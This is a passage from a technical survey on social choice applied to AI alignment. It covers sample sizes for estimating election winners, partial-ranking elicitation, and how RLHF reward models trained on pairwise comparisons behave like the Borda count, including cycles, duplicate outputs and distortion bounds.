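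Copeland needs more precise estimates because it counts only who wins each contest. Changing a few votes can reverse several narrow contests at once, so a large margin of victory guarantees only leads that are smaller by a factor of about log m in individual contests. For elimination voting, the estimate can go wrong in any round. Because nobody knows in advance which alternatives will survive, the proof estimates the first-place counts for every possible set of survivors, or 5,120 counts for ten alternatives. With ε at 0.1, this requires about 245,000 voters. The number needed may be far smaller, since the only lower bound Bhattacharyya and Dey prove for elimination voting is the one for plurality.

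### When the factorial returns

The last row of the table covers all homogeneous rules, those that use only the share of voters who hold each ranking. Bhattacharyya and Dey assume nothing else about the rule, so they estimate all m! shares. They require each estimate to be accurate to within ε/(2m!) because the errors could all work against the winner. The sample size grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, which produces the factor m!². With ten alternatives and ε at 0.1, the sample is about 5 × 10^16 rankings, or roughly six million for every person alive.

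A standard argument removes the square by applying Hoeffding's inequality to sets of rankings instead of single rankings. If the sample misjudges no set's share by as much as ε, then changing fewer than εn votes would turn the population's profile into the sample's, and the winner must be the same. There are 2^(m!) sets, and the logarithm reduces this number to about 0.69 × m!. When ε is 0.1, the following samples are enough for any homogeneous rule with 95% confidence:

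| Alternatives | Voters |
|---|---|
| 3 | 393 |
| 5 | 4,344 |
| 10 | about 126 million |

With three alternatives, a designer can estimate the whole profile from a small sample and choose the rule later. With ten, the required sample size still includes one factor of m!, because the sample has to approximate the share of voters who hold each ranking. The Borda and pairwise calculations don't require this. A sample of 9,370 rankings can contain at most 0.26% of the 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten alternatives, so the estimated share of nearly every ranking is zero. The sample still gives accurate pairwise shares, because each one is the sum of the shares of 1,814,400 rankings, and the errors in those mostly cancel.

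### Drawing rankings from the voters' models

Sampling also works when the rankings come from models of the voters. Each draw has two stages:

1. Pick a voter at random, with the same chance for everyone.
2. Draw a ranking from that voter's model.

The probability of drawing a particular ranking is the average of the probabilities that the voters' models assign to it. This average is the ranking's share in the average profile, so each draw is equivalent to one random vote from that profile. Repeating both stages gives independent votes, so the sample sizes above apply unchanged.

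Sampling does not require calculating the probability of any ranking, which Noothigattu and colleagues feared might be hard. Drawing a ranking from the Thurstone–Mosteller model means generating one random number per alternative and sorting the alternatives by those numbers. For ten alternatives, 9,370 draws need 93,700 random numbers, which a computer can generate in milliseconds.

Each draw needs a new voter, because rankings from the same voter are not independent. Ten rankings from each of 937 voters also make 9,370, but if each voter's model puts nearly all its probability on one ranking, the ten will be almost identical. The sample then gives little more information than one ranking from each voter.

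This method is a fast alternative to averaging the voters' weights. In the earlier example, the averaged model chose z although about 58.6% of the rankings sampled from the voters' models put x first. By Hoeffding's inequality, 201 draws are enough for x to win with 95% probability, whether there are a thousand voters or 1.3 million. With two alternatives, the designer can skip the second stage and average the drawn voters' exact probabilities of preferring x, which removes some of the noise. Either way, the sample reproduces the models' votes, including any errors in predicting people's preferences.

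### Results too close for a sample

In the 23-voter example, A beats B by 12 to 11. If we sample 22 of the voters at random, there is a 12/23 chance that the missing voter prefers A, which leaves the sample tied 11 to 11 and the contest undecided. The margin of victory is 1 under plurality, Borda, elimination voting, maximin and Kemeny. For instance, if one BCA voter switched to CAB, both maximin and Kemeny would elect C instead of B.

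Suppose millions of people hold the five rankings in the same proportions. A random sample of 101 voters correctly shows C beating A 99.9% of the time and B beating C 91% of the time, but A beating B only 67% of the time. Raising the last figure to 95% takes a sample of about 1,430 voters.

A mistake about such a close contest may matter little with only two alternatives, since almost as many people want one as the other, but it can matter more when there are others. In this example, elimination voting elects whichever of A and B wins their contest, and more voters rank A last than rank B last.

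A designer usually doesn't know the margin of victory before sampling. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (Dey and Narahari, 2015) shows how to estimate it from the sample itself. For Borda and other rules that give points for positions, a sample of (12/ε²) ln(2m/δ) votes is enough, where m is the number of alternatives and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The error is then at most a third of the true margin plus εn, where n is the number of voters. With ten alternatives, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, this means 7,190 votes. The εn term alone is 10% of the electorate, so the estimate can reveal a landslide but can't establish who won a close election.

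Another approach is to keep sampling until the lead is clear, but each check of the results is another chance for random error to produce a false leader. Dey and colleagues handle this for two candidates by working in rounds. In each round, they look for a lead a third as large as in the previous round, draw a larger sample, and use a much smaller part of the permitted risk of error. Sampling therefore stops earlier in a landslide than in a close race.

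### Shortlists, blocs and many issues

Sometimes the group needs a shortlist of k alternatives that represents its different parts. Kehne studies voters who each name the alternatives they approve of. Justified representation requires that if at least 1/k of the voters all approve of the same alternative, at least one of those voters approves of something on the shortlist. Kehne's method needs a sample that grows roughly as k⁴ log(m/δ), and some populations require at least about k³. Doubling the shortlist therefore multiplies the required sample by between 8 and 16, ignoring logarithms.

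These samples are large because the room for error is small. Every population has a shortlist that meets a slightly stricter standard, which protects any such group with more than 1/(k + 1) of the voters. A sampling method can aim for this standard and still meet the ordinary one despite small errors, but the two thresholds differ by only about 1/k².

The stricter standard itself leaves no room for error, and Kehne proves that no sample size fixed in advance works for every population. Suppose 26 people are choosing a shortlist of four. They split into four groups of five and one group of six, and each group approves only its own favourite. Only the group of six has more than a fifth of the voters, so only its favourite must be on the list. If 25 people answer and the missing person belongs to this group, all five groups look equally large.

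Rules that vote in two steps can also require large samples. If an AI developer gives each region one vote, which goes to the most popular alternative there, the sample must cover enough regions and enough people in each to identify its favourite. The method of Dey and colleagues needs a total sample that grows with about 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². They prove that this is close to the best possible for methods that draw regions at random and then the same number of voters in each. The two-stage draws from voter models avoid this increase because the rule is applied only once, to all the drawn rankings together.

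*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) considers a group that must settle many issues with one policy. Each data point is a random person's opinion on a random issue. Qiu treats the preference datasets used to train language models as samples of this kind. If each issue has two possible answers, the number of opinions needed grows with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the set of allowed policies. This dimension is the largest number of issues for which the allowed policies include every combination of answers. Policies that can answer 100 issues in any combination can fit chance patterns in the sample more easily than policies that must answer all 100 by a single principle, so they need more data.

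This guarantee requires random issues as well as random people. If a developer recruits participants at random but writes the questions by hand, the result shows what people think about those questions and may not apply to the ones users ask. Language models can also represent so many different policies that a bound based on this dimension may require far more data than anyone has.

### Saving questions without saving the search

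Sampling reduces the number of people who have to take part. *Deliberation via Matching* (2025) applies sampling to a procedure in which voters who disagree about two alternatives discuss them in pairs. The full procedure can require each voter to join a discussion for every pair of alternatives, or up to 45 discussions for ten alternatives. The sampled version draws a separate group of voters for each pair of alternatives, and the size of each group grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. With high probability, it comes close to the full procedure's guarantee, which limits how much worse the winner can be for the voters overall than the best alternative.

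Sampling also saves any computing time that depends on the number of voters. For twenty alternatives, calculating the pairwise shares for 1.3 million models takes about 248 million steps, while counting them in 11,170 sampled rankings takes about 2.1 million.

But sampling voters does not reduce the number of alternatives. To find the Kemeny ranking of twenty alternatives, the dynamic programme must process the same subsets, about a million of them, whether the pairwise table comes from the sample or from everyone. Shrinking the sample does not make the general problem easy either, because Peters proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with three voters. Bhattacharyya and Dey note that a few votes can contain enough information to determine the winner even under rules whose winner is NP-hard to compute.

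The Kemeny ranking of the sample is a good approximation of the true Kemeny ranking, though it can put a different alternative first. With ten alternatives and every pairwise share accurate to within 0.02, it disagrees with voters on at most 1.8 more of the 45 pairs, on average, than the true Kemeny ranking does.

### Volunteers are not a random sample

All these guarantees assume that every voter has the same chance of being drawn. Suppose 48% of a population prefers x to z, and these people are twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey. About 65% of the answers will then favour x. Surveying more people in the same way reduces the random error but not this bias.

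Dey and colleagues work out how much sampling bias a plurality election can tolerate. They let γ be the largest difference, over all possible groups of voters, between the group's share of the population and its chance of providing the next answer. If γ is smaller than the margin of victory ε, a sample of 3 ln(2/δ)/(ε − γ)² is enough. With a margin of 10%, a bias of 5% raises this sample size from 1,107 to 4,427. If the bias is at least as large as the margin, the guarantee doesn't hold for any sample size. It therefore doesn't cover the survey about x and z, where γ is about 17% and the margin is 2%.

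The 1.3 million people who judged dilemmas on the Moral Machine website chose to visit it. Randomly sampling from the models of these visitors can estimate their collective view accurately, but the wider public's view may differ. Weighting the answers by age or country corrects for an unbalanced mix of ages or countries, provided that visitors think like other people of the same age and country. If they don't, a small random sample of the public can give a better estimate than a huge group of volunteers. With 1,000 randomly chosen people, the estimated percentage who hold a view is usually within three points of the true figure, whereas an estimate from 1.3 million volunteers whose views differ from the public's by five points will be off by about five.

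## Asking each person about only a few alternatives

Random sampling reduces how many people have to answer, but each of them still has to rank every alternative, which is too much to ask when there are hundreds. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) cites experiments in which voters who faced six candidates instead of three spent less effort learning their positions and relied more on arbitrary rules of thumb. Polis, an online platform that Taiwan's government used to gauge opinion on ride-sharing apps, shows each participant only some of the opinions others have submitted.

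### What small questions can reveal

A query of size t asks voters to rank only t of the m alternatives. Comparing two alternatives is a query of size 2. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz assume the best case, in which enough random voters answer each query to reveal exactly what share of the population holds each ranking of those t alternatives. The method has no data linking one person's answers to different queries.

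Even queries about all but one of the alternatives can't always determine the winner under plurality or elimination voting. These two electorates of 12 voters show why:

| Voters | First electorate | Second electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ABCD | BACD |
| 2 | BACD | ABCD |
| 2 | CBAD | CABD |
| 2 | DBAC | DABC |
| 1 | ABDC | BADC |
| 1 | CDAB | CDBA |
| 1 | DCAB | DCBA |

The second electorate is the first with A and B swapped. In the first, A has four first places, C and D have three each, and B has two. Plurality therefore elects A in the first electorate and B in the second, and so does elimination voting. Yet every query about three alternatives gives the same result in both. For example, when asked to rank A, B and C, four voters in each electorate answer ABC, four BAC, two CAB and two CBA.

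A and B are neighbours on every list, so a query that leaves out one of them can't detect the swap. A query that includes both must leave out C or D. Each electorate has two voters who rank the alternatives ABCD and two who rank them BACD, and these balance each other. In the first electorate, the other eight voters put A above B if neither or both of C and D are ranked above the pair, and B above A if exactly one is. In the second, they do the reverse. If the query leaves out D, the answers don't show whether D was ranked above the pair, and the two cases are equally common.

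Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz extend this construction to any number m of alternatives. They prove that, for every method limited to queries about fewer than m alternatives, there is a population where it finds the plurality winner with probability at most 1/m, which is no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or voters. The same holds for elimination voting. Their proof for that rule adds an almost perfectly balanced group of voters, among whom each elimination determines which alternative is eliminated next. A difference that no query can detect determines which alternative is eliminated first, and therefore which one wins.

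Borda avoids the problem because it needs only the pairwise table. It gives A and B 22 points each in both electorates.

Borda and plurality are both scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each position. To compute a scoring rule from small queries, one can go through every set of t alternatives and count how often an alternative comes kth. An alternative that is jth on a voter's full list comes kth in

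(j − 1 choose k − 1) × (m − j choose t − k)

of these sets, because such a set needs k − 1 of the alternatives above it and t − k of those below. Each k from 1 to t gives one scoring rule. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz prove that queries of size t can compute exactly the weighted sums of these t rules. For any other scoring rule, no method can guarantee better than a guess.

With four alternatives and queries of size 3, counting first places gives the points 3, 1, 0, 0, because a voter's top alternative comes first in all three sets that contain it and the second comes first in only one. With queries of size t, the computable rules are those whose points are a polynomial of degree at most t − 1 in the position. For pairs, the points must lie on a straight line, so Borda is the only computable rule that rewards higher positions. Queries of size 3 also allow parabolas, such as 3, 1, 0,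 0. Plurality gives zero points to every position except first, which requires a polynomial of degree m − 1 and therefore queries about all m alternatives.

A designer who wants to use plurality can show everyone the full list and ask only for their favourite. Alternatively, each person can make m − 1 pairwise comparisons among the m alternatives, carrying the preferred alternative into the next comparison each time. The impossibility result does not apply to the second method because each comparison depends on the same person's previous answer.

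### How many queries a rule needs

If a population is evenly split on every pair of alternatives except one, the alternative that leads in that pair is the Borda winner, and a method that never asks about the pair can only guess. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz generalize this argument. If a scoring rule needs queries about at least t* alternatives, a method that is always right must, in the worst case, include every set of t* alternatives in some query.

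For Borda with 100 alternatives, this means comparing all 4,950 pairs, which takes at least 495 queries of size 5, since each covers ten pairs. Even if a method chooses its queries at random, making only half of the comparisons gives it at most a 51% chance of finding the winner in the worst case.

Finding a Condorcet winner takes far fewer comparisons. The method is to run a knockout tournament and then compare its winner with every alternative it has not yet met. With 100 alternatives, 192 comparisons are enough either to find a Condorcet winner or to show that none exists. Each comparison is by the whole population, so in practice it needs its own sample of voters.

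### Approximating the Kemeny ranking

Kemeny's rule also needs only the pairwise table. George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings*, study a system that repeatedly picks a pair of alternatives and asks a random voter which one they prefer. They want a ranking with at most ρ more disagreements per voter, on average, than the true Kemeny ranking, with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that it is enough to ask about each pair

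½ × (m(m − 1)/ρ)² × ln(m(m − 1)/δ)

times. With ten alternatives, ρ at 1.8 and δ at 0.05, this is about 9,370 answers per pair, or about 422,000 in total. A sample of 9,370 complete rankings gives the same guarantee, and sorting ten alternatives takes a person at most 25 comparisons, or about 234,000 for the whole sample. Small questions make each person's task easier but can increase the total work.

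The guarantee assumes that the voters are drawn at random and that the system computes an exact Kemeny ranking from the estimated table, an NP-hard problem in general. If the population is small and nobody answers the same question twice, fewer answers are enough. With 1,000 voters, for example, about 904 need to answer each question.

The guarantee limits the number of disagreements, but the order can still be completely wrong. George and Dimitrakakis prove that when opinion is almost evenly split, leaving out one voter can exactly reverse the Kemeny ranking.

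Choosing each question based on earlier answers can reduce the number of answers needed. Anyone who prefers A to C must also prefer A to B or B to C. If at most 10% of voters prefer A to B and at most 15% prefer B to C, then at most 25% can prefer A to C. After each answer, the system uses such limits to narrow the range of possible percentages for every pair. It then asks about the pair with the widest range, or the pair whose answer should narrow the ranges most.

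George and Dimitrakakis tested these strategies on simulated electorates of ten voters. When nobody answered the same question twice, the strategies needed clearly fewer answers than asking about all pairs equally often. When the system could repeat questions, the strategies that looked ahead often got stuck on the same few pairs. With four alternatives, the theoretical sample size was a wasteful 6,576 answers, even though ten voters comparing six pairs can give only 60 different answers.

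### Choosing a winner from partial rankings

When every voter can take part but none gives a complete ranking, the system can use the minimax regret method. *Group Decision Making with Partial Preferences* (Lu, 2015) defines an alternative's maximum regret as the most points by which it could trail the true winner, over all the ways of completing the voters' rankings. The method picks the alternative whose maximum regret is smallest.

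Suppose the 23 voters have named only their favourites, with 8 choosing A, 9 choosing B and 6 choosing C, and the group wants the Borda winner. B would do worst against A if the A voters all put B last and everyone else put A second. A would then gain 16 points on B from the A voters and 6 from the C voters, and lose 9 from the B voters, finishing 13 points ahead. C could finish at most 11 points ahead of B, so B's maximum regret is 13. The figures for A and C are 16 and 20, so the method picks B, which has the lowest. On the complete rankings, B finishes one point behind C, the Borda winner.

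To decide what to ask next, Lu's strategy compares the current choice with the rival that could beat it by the most points, here A. It then picks the voter whose answer could reduce that possible gap most. Here that is one of the C voters, because learning that this person prefers B to A would reduce the gap by two points. After all six C voters have answered, the smallest maximum regret falls from 13 to 9. Proving that C is the winner takes more answers because the result is so close. At least 12 of the other 17 voters would have to answer, even if they were chosen in the best possible way.

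Lu tested the strategy on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 complete ballots from the 2002 Irish election in Dublin North, where 12 candidates ran. The table shows the average number of comparisons per voter.

| | Sushi | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the Borda winner with Lu's strategy | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| Proving the Borda winner with random questions | 20.6 | 31.2 |
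| Sorting a complete ranking | 25 | 33 |

An approximate answer took far fewer questions. In Dublin North, 5.8 comparisons per voter reduced the smallest maximum regret to 18% of its initial value.

If people answer truthfully, the limit on regret holds with certainty, unlike a guarantee based on sampling. The time needed to compute minimax regret grows only with the number of voters times m³ for scoring rules, but the problem is co-NP-hard for Copeland, ranked pairs and elimination voting. The method can also pick an alternative that couldn't win under any completion of the rankings. Lu defends this because such an alternative can be a compromise that is sure to finish close behind the winner.

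### Sampling issues as well as people

Qiu's representative social choice framework settles many issues with one policy and samples both issues and people. It defines a policy's agreement with the population as the probability that the policy gives the answer a random person prefers on a random issue.

Qiu's main bound covers issues with two possible answers. Let V be the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the set of allowed policies, which measures how freely they can combine answers. Suppose the number of sampled opinions is at least

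(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

for some constant c. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed policy's agreement with the sample is within ε of its agreement with the population. The bound has to cover every policy at once because the system picks the one that fits the sample best, and part of that fit is luck. The policy it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best allowed one.

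Limiting the allowed policies reduces the number of opinions needed. With only ten policies, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 7,490 opinions are enough to estimate each one's agreement to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If the policies can answer 100 issues in any combination, there are 2^100 of them, and the same calculation gives about 91,300 opinions. However, the best of ten policies may match people's views much less well than the best of 2^100. With no limit on the policies and infinitely many issues, V is infinite, and a policy could match the majority view on every sampled issue but answer all the others arbitrarily.

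The bound applies to average agreement across issues. If an issue makes up 1% of the draws, a policy's answer on it changes the average by at most one percentage point, so the policy could go against nearly everyone on that issue and still score well.

Sampling doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem either. Qiu proves that no sample-based method can satisfy probabilistic versions of unanimity and independence together with a convergence condition when issues have three or more possible outcomes and the policy may combine rankings freely.

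### One comparison per person or two

As an earlier example showed, people may split evenly between two chatbot responses because they are generally indifferent or because two groups have firm, opposing preferences. In their survey of AI alignment, Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters to a designer who would rather give everyone a moderately good response than delight half the users and disappoint the rest.

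Let p be the probability that a particular person picks x. One answer per person reveals only the average of p, which is ½ whether everyone is indifferent or people are split into two equal, firm camps. If each person answers twice, and the second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, the probability that the two answers match is ½ plus twice the variance of p. This is 50% if everyone is indifferent and 100% if there are two firm camps.

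Real people remember their answers, so a designer would normally ask about a different pair the second time. Interpreting the two answers together requires a model that connects the pairs. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) uses a model where each voter has a vector of weights for the features of the alternatives, and all the vectors have the same length. One comparison per voter is enough to estimate the average vector, and so to find the alternative with the highest total welfare. Two per voter are enough to identify the whole distribution of vectors.

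For example, one group of chatbot users might be split evenly between wanting cautious and direct answers, with no preference about length, while another is split evenly between wanting long and short answers, with no preference about caution. Everyone chooses between a long cautious answer and a short direct one, then between a short cautious answer and a long direct one. Both groups split 50 to 50 on both questions. But each person in the first group picks the cautious answer both times or the direct answer both times, while each person in the second group picks a cautious answer once and a direct answer once.

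The result about total welfare depends on the model's assumption that no one cares more than anyone else overall. Suppose instead that 80% of people value x over y by 0.5, the other 20% value y over x by 4.6, and their answers are noisy as in the Plackett–Luce model. The answers would split almost exactly 50 to 50, although x is worse than y by 0.52 on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states more generally that anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine the average reward when people's preferences differ. If each person answered twice independently, the two answers would match 62% of the time. That rules out everyone being indifferent between x and y, but other mixtures of people would give the same figure.

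Other kinds of questions can also reveal more. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that asking people to choose the best of three responses gives enough information to learn how their opinions of different responses are correlated, and that pairwise comparisons do not. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether apparent disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or views hidden by a forced choice between two answers. Letting people answer "no preference" would reveal some of those views. Halpern and colleagues add that the time people take to answer can show how strongly they feel.

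Asking two questions per person helps only if the developer records which answers came from the same person. Without that record, the developer can learn no more about polarization from two comparisons by each of 500 people than from one comparison by each of 1,000.

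## The voting rule inside a reward model

Most developers of language models pool people's comparisons without using the record of who made them. The pooled data are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as the foundational alignment technique of all the leading labs. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues object in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile conflicting preferences. Fitting a reward model to the pooled comparisons nevertheless acts as a voting rule, which is the Borda count under simple conditions.

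### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually works as follows:

1. A language model that has already learned from example answers writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. An annotator, the person judging the answers, picks the better one.
3. The developer collects many such choices and fits a reward model to them.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour.

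Step 3 normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Plackett–Luce model for two alternatives. If outputs x and y have rewards r(x) and r(y), an annotator prefers x with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. For each comparison that x wins against y, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The loss is 0.13 if x's reward is 2 higher than y's, 0.69 if the two are equal, and 2.13 if x's is 2 lower. Fitting minimizes the total loss, which is equivalent to choosing the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

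In the ideal case, step 4 multiplies the probability of each output y by e^(s × r(y)) and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The strength s is larger when the penalty is weaker.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda scores

Suppose that every possible output has its own reward, free to take any value, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. For each comparison, the developer draws two outputs independently from a distribution D. Define the Borda score of x as the probability that a random annotator prefers x to an output drawn from D, counting x against itself as a tie. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove for even sampling that the fitted rewards put the outputs in the order of their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for any D:

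1. Raise x's reward slightly. The loss changes in proportion to the gap between x's predicted and actual win rates, both averaged over opponents drawn from D.
2. At the smallest loss, no slight change can help, so the two win rates are equal. The Borda score of x is therefore the average of σ(r(x) − r(z)) over outputs z drawn from D.
3. Let f(t) be the win rate that the model predicts for an output with reward t. The function f is the same for every output, and it always rises with t. Since x's Borda score equals f(r(x)), a higher Borda score means a higher reward.

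Ernst Zermelo published the equation in step 2 in a 1929 paper on tournament results. If one output wins every comparison, no finite reward is high enough for it, so developers add a penalty on large rewards. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the Borda score then equals f(r(x)) plus a constant times r(x). This sum also rises with the reward, so the reward and the Borda score still rank the outputs in the same order.

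Suppose A, B and C are three answers to a prompt and the 23 voters are the annotators. If the developer samples the pairs evenly, the fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.29 for C, where A's is set to 0 because only differences between rewards matter. C comes first, as it does in the Borda count, where it gets 25 points to B's 24. But the annotators prefer B to C by 13 votes to 10.

Training can turn this narrow lead into near certainty. If the language model starts out writing each answer a third of the time, training with a strength of 1 makes it write C 37% of the time and B 35%. With a strength of 100, it writes C 99.7% of the time.

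An answer that most people rank first can still lose. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue first, red second and green last, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red gets 7 Borda points and blue gets 6, so a reward model scores red higher. RLHF also inherits Borda's vulnerability to misreporting. The two BCA voters who could make B win by reporting BAC could also do so as annotators, by picking A whenever they compare it with C.

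### A cycle has no reward function

The majorities among the 23 voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Rewards that matched all three would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The fitted rewards reverse two of the majorities, as the averaged model of the voters did:

| | Voters | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 65% | 57% |
| B over A | 48% | 56% |
| C over B | 43% | 51% |

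Collecting more comparisons would make the estimates in the middle column more precise, but the two columns would still differ. The fit guarantees only that each answer's average win rate is the same in both.

The Bradley–Terry model can also fail to fit majorities that form no cycle, because it requires the odds to multiply. If 60% prefer x to y and 60% prefer y to z, the odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, so the odds of x over z must be 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If the real figure is 60%, no set of rewards can fit all three percentages exactly.

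*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that with only three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that a population can have both a cycle and a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. The first result may therefore be less serious than it sounds, since a cycle among mediocre responses matters little if a good one beats them all.

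### Majority labels give Copeland

Some developers collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. Every win rate becomes 0 or 100%, so with even sampling an output's Borda score depends only on how many contests it wins, which is its Copeland score. A Condorcet winner then always gets the highest reward. In the five-person example, blue would beat red. In the 23-voter example, each answer wins one contest, so all three get the same reward, and the reward doesn't push the language model to write any of them more or less often.

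Xiao and colleagues use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice. Developers usually collect at most one label for each pair, so every recorded contest is one-sided, and an output that wins all its contests in the data gets the highest reward. The argument is correct about the data but supports weaker conclusions about the population, because one person's answer isn't a majority. Suppose a different random voter labels each of the three pairs in the 23-voter example. C wins both its contests 28% of the time, B 27% and A 18%, and the rest of the time the labels form a cycle. A reward model that gives similar answers similar rewards also tends to average the labels on similar pairs, which restores the population's win rates and therefore the Borda order.

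### Duplicates change the winner

The Borda scores depend on D, the distribution of sampled outputs. Suppose the language model writes C in two slightly different wordings. Every voter ranks the two copies next to each other, and the voters split evenly over which is better. B now gets 11 points against A and 13 against each copy of C, for a total of 37. Each copy of C gets 15 points against A, 10 against B and 11.5 against the other copy, for a total of 36.5. B gets the highest reward, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A, B and C.

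C scores higher than B only if A appears often enough in the sample, because C's advantage over B comes from beating A by more. If the developer draws both outputs from D, B gets a higher reward than C whenever A makes up less than 3/11, or about 27%, of the draws. Adding a second copy of either B or C puts B ahead of C, since it reduces A's share to a quarter. With ten copies of B and one each of A and C, A wins with 128 points, against 127.5 for each copy of B. The developer's choice of sample can therefore make any of the three answers win.

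A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near-duplicates are harder to handle. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and that the number of paraphrases in the data reflects how the answers were sampled as much as what people want.

Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by weighting each output. They represent outputs as points in a space of possible outputs, and an output's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other sampled output. During fitting, they multiply each comparison's loss by the weights of both outputs. Suppose A, B and C each stand for a third of the space. Two nearly identical copies of C then divide C's third between them, so C again gets a higher reward than B. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding an output close enough to an existing one barely changes the rewards,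 if people's preferences change only gradually across the space.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but adding near-duplicates put descriptions about art first. With the weights, the averages stayed roughly the same after the near-duplicates were added. The test shows that the problem can occur and that the weights can fix it. They acknowledge that it does not measure how common the problem is with real annotators.

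The weights depend on a measure of similarity. Procaccia and colleagues use the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts. An embedding might place "take this with alcohol" close to "don't take this with alcohol", although people's opinions of the two differ sharply, and then the guarantee wouldn't apply. The measure can also decide the winner when there are no duplicates. If half the space is closest to C, a quarter to A and a quarter to B, the weights have the same effect as adding a second copy of C, and B wins. Someone has to choose the measure, because the votes can't determine which one is right.

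The same issue affects rankings of AI models. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that the leaderboard Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons of chatbots and samples new and highly ranked chatbots more often. A chatbot's rank can therefore depend on which others it is compared with most often.

### How much usefulness can be lost

Another way to judge a voting rule is by how useful its results are to people on average. Suppose each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output. For any population, we can divide the highest average utility that any choice of outputs could achieve by the average utility the rule achieves. The rule's distortion is the largest this ratio can be across all populations. A distortion of 2 means the rule always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

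Gölz and colleagues assume that a user with utilities u(x) and u(y) prefers x with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The number β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 4.6, a user picks a worthless output over a perfect one 1% of the time. Their bounds use the quantity

K = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

and hold for unlimited data, when the trained model is free to move as far as it likes from its earlier behaviour.

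| Method | Distortion | At β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | K | 2.34 |
| Bradley–Terry learning | more than K, at most K² | between 2.34 and 5.5 |

Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to choose by lottery, achieves a distortion of K. For large β, K is about β/2, while the distortion of Bradley–Terry learning is at least about β.

To see why no method can do better, suppose 2.3% of users have a utility of 1 for one output and 0 for all the others. The remaining users have a utility of 0 for that output and 0.01 for all the others. At β = 4.6, every comparison then splits 50 to 50, because the small group's strong preference for the output offsets everyone else's weak preference against it. That output has an average utility of 0.023, which is 2.3 times the 0.0098 average of each of the others. But nothing in the data distinguishes it,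 and with a large number of outputs a method would rarely find it by chance.

In practice, the penalty in step 4 keeps the trained model close to its earlier behaviour, which can make things much worse for Bradley–Terry learning. Suppose there are three outputs, and 99% of the sampled outputs are z. The utilities are as follows:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |

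At β = 4.6, y wins 4.9% of its comparisons with z, and x wins 4.6%. Comparisons between x and y are too rare to matter, so y gets a higher reward than x. If the language model almost never writes z, and the penalty keeps it from starting, training can only shift it between x and y, so it learns to write y even though x is five times as useful on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two outputs in a comparison aren't drawn independently, the distortion can be unlimited.

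The example needs a large mismatch between the outputs that annotators compare and those that the language model writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* argues that this mismatch is the main cause of the problem. It finds that without a mismatch, RLHF can come close to the highest average usefulness that any model could reach, and that the loss stays moderate in all but extreme cases. This should reassure developers who sample comparisons from the model they are about to train, as in step 1, more than those who reuse old comparisons or take them from other models.

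Losses can also be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees and measured how much each group of drinkers lost. The distortion of Nash learning averaged 1.28 even for the worst-off group. A method that could serve different groups different coffees reduced that average to 1.08.

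### When annotators agree

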